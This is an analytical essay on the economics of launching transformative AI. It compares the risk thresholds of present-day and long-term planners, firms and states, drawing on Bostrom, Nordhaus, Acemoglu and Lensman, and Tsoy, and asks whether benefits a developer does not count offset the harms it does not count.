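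Launching the AI at once raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any *x* below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to each life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The earlier formula for a lone actor, *W*/(*W* + *D*), gives the same answers. Someone who would gain 1,360 years from success and lose 40 in a catastrophe should accept a risk of up to 1,360/1,400, or 97%.

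Bostrom doesn't recommend a gamble at those odds, because people may be able to wait for a safer system. But about 170,000 people die every day, so some people alive now would miss the benefits of a later launch. He compares the decision to a heart patient choosing when to have a risky operation. A better surgeon may be available next year, but the patient could die first.

### How long each planner would wait

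Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations to later work, but a small extension of his model shows how much they matter. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety research removes 10% of what remains each year. Suppose also that life after a successful launch is so much better that the years before it count for very little. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

*d*/(*d* + *r*)

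Here *r* is the rate at which research lowers the risk, about 10.5% a year in continuous terms, and *d* is the share of the benefits lost with each year of waiting. For the present planner, *d* is the 2.5% yearly chance that a living person dies of something else, plus any discount rate. For the long-term planner, *d* is only the discount rate, because newborns replace those who die. Without discounting, the long-term planner loses one year of benefits out of 10,000, so *d* is 0.01%.

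| Discount rate | Present planner | Long-term planner |
|---|---|---|
| None | Launches after 9 years at a 19% risk | Launches after 59 years at a 0.1% risk |
| 1% a year | After 7 years at 25% | After 17 years at 9% |
| 3% a year | After 4 years at 34% | After 8 years at 22% |

At every discount rate, the present planner launches sooner and accepts more risk than the long-term planner, because the living have limited time to benefit, while humanity as a whole can wait longer. But during a wait of 59 years, about three quarters of the people now alive would die, and an earlier success might have saved many of them.

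The people who run a sole developer are alive today and face the same temptation. Without discounting, a leader who expected to live another 20 years would launch after four years, at a 32% risk, while one who expected to live another 60 would launch after 12, at a 14% risk. Binder similarly finds in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more.

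Fear of death, which earlier seemed a reason for leaders to be careful, can therefore make them hurry if they expect AI to extend their lives. A leader who expected profits from AI but no cure for ageing would have much less to gain from launching early.

People alive today could be more cautious than these figures suggest. Bostrom points out that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, and when he allows for this reluctance, the best delays get somewhat longer. He also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he often favours developing it quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment.

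People also care about more than how long they themselves live. Jan Kulveit and others objected in the online discussion that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another participant pointed out that AI might leave people alive under the permanent control of whoever owned it, which could be worse than death. Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral view implies, a view he wouldn't endorse all things considered.

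Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, so in Bostrom's model he has more to gain from an early launch than most people, but he fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

A developer without rivals could also wait too long to launch. Bostrom describes how each group of leaders might be young and healthy enough to prefer a few more decades of safety work, and then hand the decision to successors who felt the same. The developer could keep putting off the launch this way while generations died. Competition would probably prevent such an endless delay.

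## Whether uncounted benefits offset uncounted harms

If AI cured cancer, patients would gain far more than they paid for the treatment, and the developer would collect only the payment. A developer that counts only its own gains and losses therefore ignores most of the good its AI would do as well as most of the harm. Ignoring the harm makes it too willing to launch, but ignoring the good has the opposite effect, so in principle the two errors could cancel out.

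### Comparing two shares

Suppose a developer would gain *v* if its system succeeded and lose *l* in a catastrophe, both compared with not launching. By the earlier formula for a lone actor, it accepts any risk up to:

*v*/(*v* + *l*)

A planner applies the same formula to everyone's gain, *V*, and everyone's loss, *L*. The developer's limit is higher than the planner's if *v*/*l* is greater than *V*/*L*, which is the same as:

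*v*/*V* > *l*/*L*

So the developer accepts more risk than the planner exactly when its share of the benefits exceeds its share of the losses. (The result is the same if each loss also includes the gains that a catastrophe would prevent, as private loss and global loss do.)

Suppose success would be worth $100 trillion to the world and a catastrophe would cost it $9,900 trillion. The planner then accepts a risk of up to 1%. The table shows two developers that would each keep 2% of the benefits, or $2 trillion.

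| Share of the losses | Developer's loss | Highest risk it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $9.9 trillion | 17% |
| 4% | $396 trillion | 0.5% |

The developer that bears 0.1% of the losses is far too willing to take risks, while the one that bears 4% is too cautious. The more cautious developer would abandon its system at a risk of 0.8%, even though the world's expected gain from a launch would be $20 trillion.

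The same comparison applies to how long each would wait before launching. Suppose the risk starts at 50%, research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, and everybody discounts gains and losses at 3% a year. The planner would launch after 51 years, the developer who bears 0.1% of the losses after 25, and the one who bears 4% after 58.

### How much of the benefit developers keep

The best-known estimate is from the economist William Nordhaus. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), he used data on American businesses from 1948 to 2001 to estimate that innovators kept about 2% of the value of new technology as extra profit. They kept roughly 7% at first, but the extra profit shrank by about a fifth each year as competitors caught up.

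Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for a sum between $1 and $500. Users wanted about $124 on average, but half would have accepted about $11. Across 115 million users, the average implies a benefit of $172 billion a year beyond what they pay. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the annual benefit at $183 billion by July 2026.

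Chatbot companies' revenue from consumers worldwide was about $14.2 billion in 2025. Even if all of it had come from Americans, the companies would have collected less than 8% of the value. Collis calculated a share of about 7% for 2024.

Revenue overstates what developers keep, because they also have costs. In 2025 Anthropic lost more than $8 billion from its operations on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion (Peterson 2026, *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*). On the other hand, the consumer figures leave out businesses, which also buy AI, and we can infer little from them about a technology powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

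Investors seem to expect much larger profits. Peterson calculates that if OpenAI were worth $1.43 trillion and Anthropic $2 trillion, somewhat more than they are now, they would need combined revenue of $1.4 trillion to $5.4 trillion a year within ten years. With the profit margins he assumes, that leaves about $570 billion to $1.3 trillion in cash. If this were 2% of the value their AI created, the total would be $28 trillion to $67 trillion a year, and the higher figure is more than half of the world's current output. Unless the companies are overvalued, investors expect either enormous benefits or a share well above 2%.

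### Why a monopolist might keep more

Competition is one reason the share is so small. Garicano and Saa-Requejo point out in *Three theses on AI value capture* that a business can switch AI suppliers by changing a setting. Models that anyone can download also limit what the leading companies can charge. The same amount of text cost $25 from Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.15 from one Chinese model. The leading companies also have to spend their profits on the next model to stay ahead.

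A sole developer would have none of these problems. In a textbook case where demand falls steadily as the price rises, a monopolist that charges everyone the same price keeps two thirds of the value its sales create. It also prices some customers out, which reduces the benefit to the world. If it could charge each customer the most that customer would pay, it would keep all the value.

It could also make money in ways other than selling access. Peterson discusses royalties on drugs that AI helps discover, stakes in other businesses, and doing customers' work for them. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) describes companies that keep their best model for selected partners. This earns them extra profit for as long as they withhold the model, because competition among ordinary models doesn't erode that profit.

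Even a monopolist would capture only part of the value AI creates. It would still need chips, and Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect chipmakers to take a large part of that value. They expect much of the rest to go to organisations that learn to use AI well. AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack* finds that companies supplying the infrastructure for earlier technologies mostly failed to capture the value that infrastructure created. But it warns that AI companies are moving into products that customers will find harder to leave.

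### The test for a firm

If a catastrophe killed everyone alive, Anthropic would bear about 1/67,000 of the loss, assuming it would lose only the market value it could have kept by not launching. If it kept 2% of the benefits of a new system, that share would be more than 1,300 times its share of the loss. It would be too cautious only if it kept less than $1 of every $67,000 of benefit.

This firm would accept a 93% risk, compared with the planner's 1%. If an executive's fear of death added $1.4 trillion to the firm's loss, as in the earlier example, the executive would still accept 88%. If the firm instead gave outsiders' gains and losses a thousandth of the weight of its own, its limit would fall to 17%.

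The firm's share of the benefits could be far below 2% if AI lengthened people's lives, because few people could pay what the extra years were worth to them. Suppose AI gave each living person a benefit worth as much as their life, and the firm collected $100 trillion, nearly a year of the world's output. The firm would then receive 0.09% of the benefits, which is still 57 times its share of the losses.

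These figures leave out future generations, who wouldn't affect the comparison if they added to the world's benefits and losses in the same proportion.

### The test for a state

The objection is much stronger for a state, because a state bears a far larger share of the losses. The United States would bear about 4% of them if everyone died and every life counted equally. Its share of the benefits would include an American-owned developer's profits and what American users gained.

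If the developer kept 2% of the benefits and the rest were spread evenly across the world's population, Americans would receive 5.9% of the benefits, slightly more than their 4% share of the losses. The benefits and harms to other countries that the United States leaves out would then nearly offset each other, and it would accept a risk of about 1.5% where the planner accepted 1%.

Uncounted benefits offset uncounted harms less fully if Americans gain more than other people do. If users' benefits were shared in proportion to national income instead of population, Americans would receive about 27% of the total, and their government would accept a risk of up to 6.5%. If benefits were shared in proportion to population but the developer kept two thirds of them, as in the textbook monopoly, the limit would be about 15%.

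A state that owned the developer would be too cautious only if the benefits went disproportionately to foreigners. This could happen if AI's main benefit were cures for diseases that are common in poor countries and rare in the United States. If Americans received 2% of the total benefits, their government would be the over-cautious developer in the table above. A coalition of half the world's people would receive about 51% of evenly spread benefits and bear 50% of the losses, so it would choose almost the same limit as the planner.

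### Gains taken from others

Some of a developer's gains come at other people's expense. If a company used its market power to charge customers an extra $10 billion for the same service, it would gain $10 billion and they would lose the same amount. A planner would count no net benefit, but the company would count the $10 billion when deciding how much risk to take.

Such gains can quickly undo the objection. The over-cautious developer in the table expects to gain $2 trillion if it avoids a catastrophe and to lose $396 trillion if it doesn't. If it could also take $2 trillion from others, its gain would equal 4% of the world's benefit, the same as its share of the losses, and it would accept a 1% risk of catastrophe, as the planner does. If it could take $30 trillion, it would accept a 7.5% risk.

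A sole developer might even launch a system that was useless to the world. If it could take $30 trillion from others and gain nothing else, it would still accept a 7% risk of catastrophe, whereas a planner would accept none.

Power, like money, can be taken from others. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) discusses how concentration in the AI market could lead to an unprecedented accumulation of power as the technology becomes more transformative. A government with the only advanced AI might dictate terms to other countries, and any hold on office its leaders gained, as described earlier, would also come at other people's expense.

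The same use of AI can also produce both private gain and public harm. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies.

### How fast to adopt a risky technology

Acemoglu and Lensman examine how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might prove harmful. In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if so, it arrives after 20 years on average. It then causes damage worth one to five times the output of each industry that uses the technology, and half of those industries can't go back to the old technology. The longer the world goes without a disaster, the less likely it is that one is coming.

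The best course is to begin with the least dangerous uses and expand slowly. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. A better technology should be adopted more slowly because its misuse does more damage and its rapid growth reduces the loss from a short delay.

Firms adopt too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage. In the illustration, an industry that does damage worth five times its output bears a share worth about 2.2 times its output. Under the paper's formulas, firms would complete adoption in about 31 years instead of the optimal 43 in one case, and in about 40 years instead of 59 in another.

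But Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that firms keep everything they produce as profit. If their equations are adjusted so that a firm keeps only part of the value of its output, whichever technology it uses, the firm adopts too early only if its share of the value exceeds its share of the damage, the same test as before. The industry that bears 2.2 of every 5 units of damage, or 45%, would adopt too early if it kept more than 45% of the value, too late if it kept less, and much too late if it kept Nordhaus's 2%.

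This is the best case for the objection, but it depends on firms bearing a large share of the damage. A firm that bore 1/67,000 of it would still adopt too early. The model also describes users of a technology, whose choices don't affect whether the disaster happens, while a sole developer's launch could cause it.

Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax on using the technology, set separately for each industry, would keep firms from adopting it too quickly. If firms kept little of the value they created, some industries would need a subsidy instead.

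### Paying for safety

Uncounted benefits affect the developer's spending on safety differently from its choice between launching, waiting and giving up. A catastrophe would destroy the benefits of success as well as doing damage, so the developer compares the cost of safety with the chance of losing *v* + *l*, while the planner compares it with the chance of losing *V* + *L*. Benefits that the developer doesn't count are therefore another reason it spends too little.

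The over-cautious developer in the table has $398 trillion at stake, including its hoped-for gain, and the world has $10,000 trillion. If each billion dollars spent on safety removes about 5% of the remaining risk, as in the earlier worked example, the developer leaves 25 times as much risk as the planner would. It requires a safer system than the planner would before launching, but it still spends too little on safety.

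A developer may also pass up a good project if its own share of the benefits wouldn't cover the cost of safety. With a starting risk of 10%, this developer would build nothing if it expected to gain less than about $172 billion, however much the world would benefit.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies underpayment for safety in more detail. In its setup, one company supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the model gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency pays the fine or suffers the damage to its reputation. The supplier gains from a safer model only by charging the agencies more, and it must negotiate the fee with each of them.

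The supplier pays the full cost of its safety training but receives only part of the value. Suppose it charges a flat subscription and gets half of the gains from each bargain, and quadrupling its safety training data only doubles the data's usefulness to the agencies. By Tsoy's formulas, it then collects about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. If the agencies also do their own safety training, they make up the shortfall, so the final product is no less safe but costs more to make safe. If they rely entirely on the supplier, the product can be less safe.

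Competition between the agencies has the opposite effect. A safer model lowers an agency's costs and helps it take customers from the others, so agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. This incentive to gain at other agencies' expense is why the supplier doesn't always underinvest in safety.

A supplier with more bargaining power would invest more in safety, because it would receive more of the value. Monopoly could therefore make a developer safer in one respect, though a larger share of the benefits also makes it more willing to launch. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and his main measure of welfare omits direct harm to consumers.

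### When the balance tips

For a company, the answer depends on how many people a catastrophe would kill. Suppose the catastrophe would ruin a company worth $1.75 trillion and each life is worth $14.2 million. The table shows the number of deaths at which the company's share of the losses equals its share of the benefits. The company is too willing to launch if more people than that would die, and too cautious if fewer would.

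| Company's share of the benefits | Number of deaths |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 123 million |
| 2% | 6 million |
| 7% | 1.6 million |
| Two thirds | 62,000 |

If the company captures 2% of the benefits it creates, as Nordhaus estimated for innovators, the objection that uncounted benefits offset uncounted harms holds for an accident that kills a million people and ruins the company, but fails for a pandemic that kills ten million. If the company would lose only a tenth of its value, the objection fails above about 600,000 deaths. Any profit or power that the company could take from others lowers that threshold further.

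For a state facing a catastrophe that could kill everyone, the relevant figure is its citizens' share of the world's benefits, plus whatever the state would take from others. The threshold for the United States is about 4%. The surveys of chatbot users cover only Americans and today's products, so they can't show whether the country is above or below that threshold.
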